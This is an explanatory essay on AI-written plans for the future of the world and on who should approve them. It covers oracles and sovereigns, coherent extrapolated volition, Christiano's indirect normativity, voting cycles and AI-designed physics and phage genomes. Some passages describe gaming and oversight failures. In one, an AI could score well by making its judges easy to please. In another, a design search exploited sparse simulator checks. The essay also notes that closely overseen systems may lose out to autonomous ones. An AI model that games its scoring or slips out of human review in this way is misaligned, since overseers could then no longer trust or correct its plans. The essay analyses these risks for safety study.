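# AI-written plans for the future of the world, and who should approve them

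## What a fully specified world plan is

A world plan sets out in detail how a large part of the future world would be arranged, and the steps for getting there. People have long written partial ones. Governments have planned whole economies, and engineers have drawn up schemes for damming seas and colonising planets. An AI that reasons faster than people and keeps far more detail in view could write a more complete plan. It might work out a design for new industries, new physical infrastructure or new kinds of minds before any person had looked at it. People would then have to decide whether the plan should go ahead, if they got the chance. The subject belongs partly to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and partly to political philosophy, where people have long argued about who may decide for whom.

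A world plan differs in four ways from the plans that firms and ministries write every year. It covers a large part of the world. It is detailed enough to settle most of the choices that later people would otherwise have made for themselves. It runs past the working lives of those who start it. And much of it is hard to undo once it is under way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI safety, offered a test for this last property in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), which discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. He calls a plan "abortable" if one can at any time convert it fairly quickly into a plan with low impact. If somebody presses the abort button while an AI is halfway through building nanomachines, the nanomachines have to stop too, and switching off the AI alone does not abort the plan. A world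 plan contains steps after which it can no longer be converted in this way.

All four are matters of degree. The fourth probably matters most, because a vast, detailed, centuries-long plan that people could drop at any time would be close to a mere proposal.

Suppose somebody asks an AI how to power and settle the inner solar system, and the AI returns a plan of 40 million pages. The plan specifies a 200-year programme that includes energy collectors around the Sun and 10 billion digital minds of a new design. A digital mind runs on a computer and may have experiences or interests. The first irreversible step comes in year 12. Until then, people can abandon the plan and lose only the money and effort they have put in.

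The settlement plan differs from the goal behind it. A goal specifies the outcomes somebody wants but not how to reach them, so many incompatible plans would count as settling the inner solar system. Yudkowsky gives the example of an instruction to paint all the cars on Earth pink. An AI could carry it out with poisonous paint, by painting everything that might possibly be a car, or with self-replicating machines that carry on after the last car is done. Somebody who agreed to pink cars has not agreed to any of that. A policy, such as a carbon tax, is a rule for acting as circumstances arise, and it leaves most of the resulting world unspecified. A forecast describes what its author expects to happen. A world plan contains thousands of forecasts, since every step depends on a prediction about the steps before it, but it also sets out what people should do. A constitution establishes who may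 make decisions and by what procedure, but leaves the decisions to them.

The first Soviet five-year plan, which ran from 1928 to 1932, comes close to meeting the definition and counts as a small-scale world plan. It covered the economy of a very large country and set output targets for each industry. Its horizon was short and officials revised the targets repeatedly while it was running, but some of its effects could not be undone. The forced collectivisation of farms that went with the plan helped to bring about a famine that killed millions of people. Under the definition, a plan therefore has to count as irreversible if its effects can't be undone, even when the plan itself is easy to amend.

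An AI-designed drug does not count as a fully specified world plan at all, even though its design specifies every atom, a level of detail no economic plan has ever reached. The design covers only one molecule, regulators review the drug in stages, and the company can withdraw it, though withdrawal does not undo harm to patients. Fine detail and an AI author are therefore not enough to make something a world plan.

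A national constitution has the scope and time horizon of a fully specified world plan, but not the detail. The American constitution has been in force since 1789. Some constitutions also contain parts that nobody may lawfully undo. Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity. But the American text of 1789 didn't specify where the railways would go or what people would do for a living, so later generations could decide these things for themselves.

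### Deliberation and world models

Internal deliberation is all the reasoning, search and simulation an AI may do before it gives an output or acts, whether or not people can read it. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe how it arises in current "reasoning models". Training often begins with detailed solutions written by people, which the model learns to imitate. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own solutions and receives a reward for good ones. A second model trained on human preferences judges the solutions or, in mathematics and coding, a program can check them. The trained system breaks a problem into intermediate steps and builds on the text it has already written. It can try one approach, find an error and go back to try another.

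Much of this deliberation appears as text that a person could in principle read, but some does not. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of one of OpenAI's strongest models without any written reasoning ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The model had about even odds of completing tasks that take a person probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the figure could be as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. The estimate is rough because the model came close to the limit of what the test could measure. The same researchers had earlier forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Planning the future of the solar system would take far more than half an hour of human work, but that is enough for some of the reasons behind a step to go unrecorded.

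A planner also needs a world model, the part of an AI that predicts what would follow from an action. The system plans by repeatedly proposing a step, predicting its result with the world model, scoring that result, and then keeping or changing the step. In a 200-year plan, each prediction starts from the state predicted before it, so a mistake about year 3 can invalidate all the later predictions and steps that depend on it.

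Researchers disagree about how much of a world model today's language models have. According to Kempt and Lavie, Felin and Holweg argued in 2024 that such models have no grounding in experience and so cannot form causal expectations about the world. Kempt and Lavie reply that the models' ability to correct themselves suggests a more substantial capacity than that. The dispute matters much more for whether a plan would work than for whether anyone would carry it out, because a plan with bad predictions can look just as convincing as one with good predictions.

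### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sorted advanced AIs by what they do with their conclusions. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes the types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue aims that may be very long-range. The summary suggests that the underlying differences are how far the AI acts on a set of preferences and how far people keep a say in what it does.

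The settlement plan, an engineering blueprint of forty million pages, came from an oracle. The oracle only answered a question, which did not in itself change anything in the solar system. Bostrom doubted that this makes an oracle the safe choice. He held that each type of AI could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately bring about, and that people could misuse an oracle even if it worked exactly as intended. He also thought that anyone who meant to confine a genie tightly might do better to keep it away from the world and ask it for blueprints.

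Suppose two AIs with the same world model arrive at the same plan. One is a sovereign and builds the collectors itself. The other is an oracle and gives the plan to engineers, who trust the oracle and build exactly what the plan specifies. Fifty years later, the two solar systems look alike. The engineers' involvement made a difference only if they would have refused some plans. If they would have built anything the oracle specified, they contributed only labour, and the oracle's deliberation determined everything else.

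In practice the two cases would differ somewhat. Engineers notice when a component fails or costs overrun, and one of them may object. They also work slowly, so they would have twelve years to reconsider. A written plan also cannot adjust itself to surprises as a sovereign can, but this difference may not last, because builders who meet a surprise will probably ask the oracle what to do next. If they ask often enough, the oracle will in effect be a sovereign that acts with a delay.

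In an old reply that *Superintelligence 15* quotes, Yudkowsky argues that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to find out and which of countless possible answers to give. If he is right, the settlement plan would be shaped by aims that nobody put in the question.

### Three ways review can be missing

Sometimes nobody sees the plan. A sovereign may act without describing it first, and an oracle may disclose only the first step, such as the drawings for a single launch site, but not the remaining two centuries of the plan. Bostrom noted that a genie or a sovereign might offer a preview of what it will do, which would at least partly solve this problem.

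People can also have every page of a plan and still not have reviewed it. Reading the settlement plan at a page every two minutes, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take more than 600 years. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the spread of the prime numbers, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude. *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that the argument passed 250,000 pages when Alpöge tried writing it out as ordinary text. The invented settlement plan is 160 times as long. Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians could at least compare the theorem at the end of the code with Riemann's own, whereas a plan for the solar system has no final statement whose truth would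 settle whether to go ahead.

A world plan is hardest to spot when no document sets it out. Thousands of AI agents might each answer a small question, such as where to dig a mine, how to share out launch slots or how much memory a digital mind should have. A competent person approves each answer, but no one looks at the answers together. By year 12, they might jointly commit everybody to something very like the settlement plan, although no AI ever deliberated about it as a whole. Strictly speaking, this is a world plan only in effect, but it still belongs here because the lack of an author doesn't make the result any better for the people who have to live with it.

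Convenience makes this more likely. *Superintelligence 15* points out that checking in with an AI once a day might be only a small burden, whereas involving a person in every decision could slow the work badly, and that closely overseen systems may lose out to more autonomous ones. Giving many small approvals is a natural compromise, but it leaves nobody with an overview. The remedies also differ from case to case. Requiring disclosure does not help people who already have 40 million pages they cannot follow, and explaining each small decision more clearly does not help if nobody has the job of working out what the decisions add up to.

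### How long AI agents work on their own

No AI has yet produced and carried out a plan on anything close to this scale. The most widely used measure of how far AI is from doing so comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, often 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the AI's success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models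 such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The figure measures difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can act alone. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because the work splits too easily into short pieces. The consequences of small tasks do add up, however, which is why small approvals can amount to a large plan. Information about how long agents can run unattended comes mostly from companies' own statements. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic saying in late 2025 that Claude could work by itself for more than 30 hours, long enough to build a workplace chat application.

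Bigger projects still involve people. Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* (2026) reports that the Riemann proof took about six weeks, with Alpöge guiding the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announces an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and also found human researchers in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmark charts imply, and that the gap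 is growing.

Of AI models' weaknesses, poor judgment bears most directly on world plans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has brought its largest gains on tasks where a program can check the answer, which isn't possible for questions such as whether there ought to be 10 billion new minds.

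## How an AI could derive a world plan from its own deliberation

An AI that plans the future of the solar system must decide whether there should be 10 billion new minds. To choose, it needs a measure of which future is better, which it can then use to search for the plan that scores highest. If it doesn't have a measure, it could try to derive one from facts about people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known proposal for doing this, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote a more formal one in 2012.

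### Planning as search

The simplest planner compares all the available actions and takes the one for which this quantity is largest:

E[U(w) | do(a)]

Christiano uses the expression in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on a website about getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In it, a is an action, which can be a single command or a long sequence of steps, such as all 200 years of the settlement plan. A possible world, w, is a whole course of events, not only its end. U is a utility function, which gives every possible world a score, with higher scores for better worlds. E stands for expected value. The AI doesn't know which world will follow, so it multiplies each world's score by its probability and adds up the results.

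The vertical bar means "given", and do(a) means that the AI supposes it carries out a, rather than learns that a has happened. Suppose space agencies have only ever built energy collectors in prosperous decades. News of a new collector would then be good evidence of prosperity, but building one might bankrupt the builder. An AI that confused the two would build collectors to become prosperous. Defining do(a) precisely is hard because a computer program will take only one of its possible actions, yet it has to work out what would have followed from all the others.

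Suppose the AI compares two plans. If it builds the settlement, there is a 70% chance of a flourishing society, with a score of 100, and a 30% chance that the new minds suffer, with a score of −50. The expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55. If it waits fifty years, it is certain to get a world with a score of 50, so it builds. If the bad outcome scored −100 instead, the expected value of building would fall to 40 and the AI would wait, even though its predictions had not changed.

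A better world model would improve the AI's probabilities, and more computing power would let it compare more plans, but neither would correct an error in U. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes the danger as a mismatch between what people intend and what they formally specify, since a superintelligent machine will act as programmed. Leaving something out of U can be as bad as getting a number wrong. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines human values as a sum of 245 components, one for each of our drives. In his example, programmers transfer rough copies of only the first ten to an AI. The AI gives the other 235 no weight, so it will sacrifice any of them for a small gain in the ten. It might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

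No real planner could score every possible plan. With only ten options each year, there are 10^200 possible 200-year plans, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. An AI would have to settle the outline first, drop unpromising branches early and fill in the details later. Christiano, too, doubts that superintelligent systems will simply compute the expression for each action in turn. The result would be the plan the AI scored highest among those it considered, and different shortcuts might have produced a different plan.

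The expression also assumes that a suitable U exists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that many approaches to alignment assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. One such approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was used to train today's chatbots on people's judgments. Yudkowsky wrote that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions and that the choice of formalism alone guarantees some mismatch, though he considered this a minor problem compared with the missing components.

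### Defining U indirectly

Indirect normativity means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is good instead of a list of what is good. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* suggests that the procedure could refer to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano's version for a single person defines U(w) as how good he would judge the world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI does not know this number and has to estimate it. *Superintelligence 21*, a summary from the reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, compares the AI to somebody who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs, and who acts on a best guess while trying to find out more.

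Christiano also offers a variant, U′(a), which is how good he would judge the *action* to be after the same reflection. Actions are familiar, whereas possible worlds are enormous, and people might have to become very different before they could evaluate one. The variant also postpones the puzzle about do(a), because the reflection now includes working out how to evaluate an action. The variant seems sensible for small actions, but it helps much less with a world plan, because an action that large is about as hard to judge as the worlds it leads to.

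In a related design, which *Superintelligence 21* quotes from Christiano, the AI estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, such an AI would play the moves that the overseer thinks are good and miss any that only a stronger player could appreciate. It would presumably start on the settlement only if it expected the overseer to approve of the first steps, but the overseer might approve of them without knowing where they lead.

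### Coherent extrapolated volition

CEV applies the indirect approach to everybody alive. The AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky explains these conditions mostly with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew more, he would ask for box B, so in a sense he wants box B.

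Thinking faster covers cases where people know the facts but haven't finished reasoning about them. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. The clause about the people we wished we were deals with conflicts inside a person. For example, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, his decision would horrify him, so the AI should leave the killing out of his volition. The AI should also extrapolate people together, because a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would become someone else.

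The rest of the definition deals with disagreement. The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes converge and support each other. Where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, it leaves the options open. If people would not want one of their desires to count, the AI ignores it. The procedure can also rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far an AI can trust an extrapolation, and he expected to replace them with something more principled. Spread is unpredictability, as when random events give you a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree after hearing the explanation.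 At a medium distance, you would need a long education before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, the wish would be incomprehensible to you.

Agreement among many people counts as coherent if it is strong, has little muddle or spread, and meets no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%.

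Ruling out a narrow range of futures should require little consensus, but steering humanity into one should require a great deal. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

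The settlement plan would do badly under this rule because it steers humanity into an extremely narrow range of futures. It would need very broad agreement on a great many details, while a veto on the new minds could require much less. An AI would also have little reason to write a 40-million-page plan if it followed Yudkowsky's view that a society living under CEV should choose a small set of background rules that people can learn and understand, and should not optimise every detail of individual lives.

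If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown rather than guess, so that any failure of the extrapolation is visible and safe.

Yudkowsky revised part of this within two days and left the revision in the published text. He decided that he had mixed up a starting procedure, meant only to find out what humanity wants, with what he called a Nice Place to Live, a society people might settle in afterwards. The rules about coherence and influence, with their bias towards "no", now belonged mainly to the society. His reason was that if every change needs near-unanimity, humanity may be stuck with whatever the programmers wrote first. The starting procedure might therefore have to let a sufficiently strong agreement replace it entirely. The instruction to stop and ask seems to survive the revision,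 since Yudkowsky presented it as a precaution for any young AI. But the barrier against detailed plans becomes much weaker, because extrapolated humanity could replace the procedure with a constitution, a legislature or another superintelligence, and nothing in the original procedure limits how much the replacement may fix in advance.

He left open whether a person he called a Last Judge should look at the outcome before anything irreversible began. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, advises against trying CEV with the first very advanced AI, because the goal is complicated and an AI on an open-ended mission is harder to make safe than one with a limited task. It recommends CEV as something people could agree in advance to attempt later, once a more limited AI has dealt with the immediate dangers.

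### Christiano's hypothetical thinker

Yudkowsky described CEV in words and said that he was leaving out the technical side. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to give a mathematically precise definition. Researchers collect high-resolution data about a real person, and the definition picks out the simplest mathematical system that would match the data. This virtual person then gets a great deal of computing power, the ability to copy himself, and a very long time to think. U is whatever he reports at the end.

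Nobody has to run this process, and it would probably be impossible to run in full. A detailed enough run might also create somebody who can suffer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of the idea, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate that number closely, and an AI might estimate U similarly. It could see that the virtual person is unlikely to recommend killing everyone without simulating centuries of his thought. It might also work out that he would tell it to keep people safe for now and ask them what they want.

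Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the definition's moral choices are hidden among its technical ones. For example, the modellers have to decide whether the virtual person should get hungry. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but the capacity to go hungry may be part of what makes people care about others who suffer. The modellers also have to choose whose brain to copy and how many years to let it run. Hardly anybody has an intuition about whether a simulated philosopher should stop after 300 years or 3,000, whereas people do have intuitions about the questions of right and wrong they have argued over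 for thousands of years.

Christiano returned to the idea in 2021, in an appendix to a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to say truthfully what it knows. This version replaces the isolated thinker with a chain of people. The first is someone alive today who can't evaluate the far future but can tell whether the next 24 hours would be good or bad, for example by whether she has eaten and is unhurt. She picks the person she would most like to decide on her behalf from all the possible people in the futures that the AI is considering. By default, this is a version of herself from the near future. That person picks a successor in the same way, and so on for a very long time. The AI then takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

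The main worry behind the change was that an AI might be clever enough to acquire power but unable to reason about an abstract definition like the one from 2012, so the definition could not guide it. A lesser worry was that the virtual thinker lives in conditions so unlike normal life that he might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from real people. The new version relies on simpler predictions about people who live in the real world under the AI's protection, and on predictions that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway. It also separates the people who judge a future from those who live in it, because otherwise the AI could earn a good score by making its judges easy to please.

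The proposal is still rough. A chain of choices can drift as small errors add up, but according to the appendix, ordinary life has the same weakness, since what people do today affects who they will be tomorrow. The chain may also lead to people in very improbable worlds. An AI may be bad at predicting such people because it didn't need to when it was only seeking power.

An AI built along these lines would spend a long time keeping people safe, meeting their basic needs and building up influence on their behalf while they worked out what they want. Little of this would look to people like carrying out a grand plan. But on the scale of the solar system, building up influence means deciding who controls the Sun's energy, so the AI could easily carry out much of a world plan before people had decided what they want.

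### How the procedure decides the result

Suppose that idealisation works perfectly and that three people have each reached a settled view. Plan A builds the energy collectors and creates the 10 billion minds. Plan B builds only the collectors. Plan C leaves the solar system alone for 1,000 years. From best to worst, Anna ranks the plans A, B, C, Boris ranks them B, C, A, and Chen ranks them C, A, B.

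The AI puts two of the three plans to a vote, then holds a vote between the winner and the third. It can do this in three orders.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

Every vote goes two to one, and the plan that enters last always wins. None of the three people changes their views, so whoever sets the order of voting decides which plan wins. The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785. The search procedure also fails on these cycles, because no utility function can make U(A) greater than U(B), U(B) greater than U(C), and U(C) greater than U(A).

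One remedy is to count how strongly people feel, but then somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of one person's feelings with another's, and that can't be worked out from the three rankings. Suppose each person gives 10 points to their favourite plan and none to their least favourite. Anna likes B almost as much as A and gives it 9, while Boris and Chen each give their second choice 1. The totals are 11 for A, 19 for B and 11 for C, so B wins. But if Chen cares three times as much about the whole matter as the other two, and the AI triples her points to reflect that, C wins with 31.

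Bargaining has the same problem. Arbital's account of CEV mentions a "parliamentary" model, in which each view gets a share of influence to use on the decisions that matter most to it. The outcome of any negotiation depends on what happens if the talks fail, and in one version a random participant then becomes dictator. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with spotting the flaw in this version. If 1% of people sincerely want everybody else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, then a failed negotiation is worth roughly 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the others, slightly worse than nothing. They would accept almost any deal, so the 1% could take nearly the whole future. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

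The AI may not avoid these problems by leaving the options open, as CEV recommends when wishes don't cohere. In this example, doing so looks a lot like plan C, which gives Chen her first choice without a vote, although Anna and Boris both prefer B.

### Whether idealisation converges

People may not have the single settled view that the voting example gave each of them. Two people who hear the cases for and against creating new minds in opposite orders may reach different conclusions, and another thousand years of thought might drive them further apart. Moods, friends and accidents could have similar effects. If different experiences would have given Anna different values, an AI has no single set of "Anna's values" to find.

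There is also no standard way to idealise a person. Giving someone a better memory might lead them to one conclusion, and giving them more patience might lead them to another. Choosing between these improvements takes a value judgment, which the procedure was supposed to provide. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* adds that people's basic norms leave most of their moral views undetermined, and that their surroundings, especially the status games they play, shape much of the rest. Some of those games make people want to protect their current views from any further reflection. If an AI idealised these people anyway, it would override that wish, but if it respected the wish, it would have nothing to extrapolate.

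Defenders of CEV mostly accept that people would diverge on many questions but deny that this defeats the idea. Arbital's account says the AI should act where people's wishes agree and otherwise not intervene. Nearly everybody would want not to be killed by a machine that makes paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings to them. If an extrapolation found no agreement even about the killing, the account says this would more likely reflect a flaw in the method than a real disagreement among people. It makes a similar point about a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. Others can still help that person by letting them choose their own topping and making sure that nobody has poisoned the pizza.

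Another reply is that several different answers might all be good enough. If two careful procedures would lead to different but wonderful futures, choosing between them by coin toss would hardly be a disaster. Yudkowsky was relaxed about this possibility, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live, although he also admitted that too much spread could make CEV unworkable as a solution. One could also idealise people less, stopping where somewhat wiser versions of them still mostly agree. That seems to me reasonable engineering advice, but somebody has to choose the stopping point, and that choice may affect the result as much as the order of voting did.

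Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment*, on Arbital, approaches convergence mathematically. Let J be a function that answers any question. A person gets a question Q, a few days to think, and free use of J on any other questions that would help. Their answer is R_J(Q). If R_J(Q) equals J(Q) for every question, further reflection changes nothing, and J represents the person's considered judgment. For example, to find out whether White can win a chess game, the person asks J about the position after each possible move, and will answer correctly if J is right about those positions.

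Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer partly at random, but not that it is unique. Christiano describes a bad case in which an answer V works like a virus, so that anyone who reads it also answers their own question with V. A function that always returns V would pass the test. He thinks this is unlikely, because people can answer some questions directly and could check their reasoning very carefully. He also notes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction. Adults may be different because they know to ask how they should approach a question, but a much wiser being might not be impressed by that.

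These replies work far better for some conclusions than for others. Almost any process of reflection would plausibly rule out killing everybody. But a complete world plan also has to settle how many minds there will be and what their lives will be like, and disagreement about these questions doesn't seem to come from hasty thinking. Philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people, can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that each seem obvious. Reflective people have to give up at least one condition, and may well give up different ones. If an AI derived a complete plan from idealised human wishes, some of the plan's content would probably come from the choice of procedure.

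### What current models prefer

Language models already make fairly consistent choices between outcomes, although nobody wrote a utility function for them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of short descriptions of outcomes, asked which they preferred, and fitted a utility score to each outcome. The choices of larger models fitted a single scale better, and in the largest models the chance of finding a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1%. Few people would endorse all of the scores. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implicitly valued lives in some countries well above lives in others.

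The same researchers tested how GPT-4o weighed rewards at different delays. Its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens, so the distant future keeps more weight than it would under a constant discount rate. In a modest exercise similar to Yudkowsky's extrapolation, they also retrained a smaller model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly and found that this reduced its political bias.

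Some of these apparent values may come from the way researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to questions about cultural values shifted with minor changes in presentation. Both studies also used models that are now well behind the best ones, and choosing between two sentences is much easier than writing a 200-year programme. Even so, an AI searching for a plan has to score a vast number of intermediate worlds using whatever preferences it has. A slight preference for the people of one country might hardly show in a single answer but could decide where launch sites and power stations go.

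## Plans for new physical systems and new kinds of minds

People know roughly how to judge familiar things such as launch sites and power stations. A world plan could also contain machines that no engineer would have thought of and minds unlike any that exist. Physicists and biologists have already had to judge AI designs they did not understand, and their experience suggests how far testing can replace understanding. New minds are harder to judge, because whoever adopts the plan also chooses what those minds will want, and could choose minds that favor the plan.

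### Designs that worked before people understood them

Gravitational waves are ripples in space caused by events such as black hole collisions. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them by bouncing laser light along pairs of four-kilometre arms, whose lengths change by less than the width of a proton when a wave passes. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a search program called Urania to look for better layouts of lasers and mirrors.

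Even ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts, so nobody could try them all. The researchers instead described one large grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable numbers, such as how much light each mirror lets through. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so a single grid can represent many layouts. Urania adjusted the numbers in thousands of these grids to raise the simulated sensitivity, and removed parts that made no difference. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had produced 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a next-generation detector designed by people, even though the researchers had first tuned Voyager's settings for each task. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 (4.1³)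 times the volume of space and should detect roughly 69 times as many mergers.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that the AI's early outputs were too complicated for people to follow, and that the team needed months to understand them even after tidying them up. The AI had added a three-kilometre ring for the light to travel around before reaching the detector, probably using a noise-reduction idea that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari thinks LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start if its builders had known about this.

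Krenn and colleagues tested the designs only in simulation, and the simulations were incomplete. The simulator calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies in the chosen range. When the researchers used fewer, Urania produced designs with very narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies. The main comparison also left out thermal noise, the slight jitter of warm mirror coatings. When the team calculated it for their simplified designs, those with very short cavities were unacceptably noisy, and the team had to restart the search with a longer minimum cavity length.

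A design from quantum optics has passed a physical test. Krenn's group used related software to look for a way to entangle two photons that had never met, which means linking them so closely that measuring one seems to fix the result for the other. The layout looked nothing like the standard one from the 1990s, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024, according to Quanta Magazine, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma in Nanjing built it and confirmed that it did. Scientific American also reports that Krenn and his colleagues needed days or weeks to make sense of the output of an early program, MELVIN, but could understand its successor's output almost at once. Some of the obscurity evidently came from how MELVIN presented its designs.

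The biological case went furthest because the researchers could make hundreds of designs and test which were viable. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used Evo 1 and Evo 2, language models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Their template was the natural phage ΦX174, which has 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA. None of six widely used gene-finding programs could find all 11 genes even in the natural phage, largely because the genes overlap.

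The team picked 302 candidate genomes and synthesised 285 of them. They put each one into *E. coli* and checked whether the culture stopped growing, as it does in under two hours with the natural phage. Sixteen of the new genomes produced working viruses. Seven of these had picked up mutations, some of which the virus needed to survive. The other nine worked exactly as the models had written them. One of the 16 carried a gene from a distant relative, a swap that had killed ΦX174 in earlier experiments. A mixture of the new phages overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, but a comparable mixture of natural phages could not.

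It took an experiment to discover that 15 of the 16 phages, and ΦX174 itself, also infected a strain of *E. coli* that nobody had known was a host. This was harmless, since phages don't infect people, and Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that the team had kept viruses that cause disease out of the training data.

### Why a 200-year system is harder to test

Krenn and colleagues name three conditions under which their method should work in other fields: an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. A plan for the solar system meets the first condition, but no simulator can reliably predict a society for 200 years, and people disagree about the objective. Planning even a few observatories raises similar difficulties. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) notes that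 geography, money and politics all restrict where detectors can go, and that turning these limits into functions an automated search can follow is impractical.

King and colleagues could tolerate 269 failures because a phage that doesn't work does nothing, and the bacteria keep growing. They also learned within hours whether a phage worked. But people have only one solar system, and fully testing a 200-year programme would mean carrying it out for 200 years.

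The phage results also give some idea of how novelty lowers the chance of success. Of the genomes with up to 25 changes that altered a protein, three out of five worked. With 25 to 50 such changes, 11 of 42 worked, and with 50 to 75, two of 14. These were all 16 of the successes, and most of the failures had far more changes. The figures come from one small virus and are not direct evidence about societies. Still, a world plan would be very different from anything that has worked before, and there would be only one attempt.

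A plan for society could have a flaw like Urania's narrow peaks. An AI that scored a future society only at each ten-year census might, without any intention to deceive, produce a plan in which life is good in census years and poor in between. The physicists solved their problem by checking more frequencies, which took only computing time. A planner would have to check everything that matters to people, and nobody has a complete list of those things.

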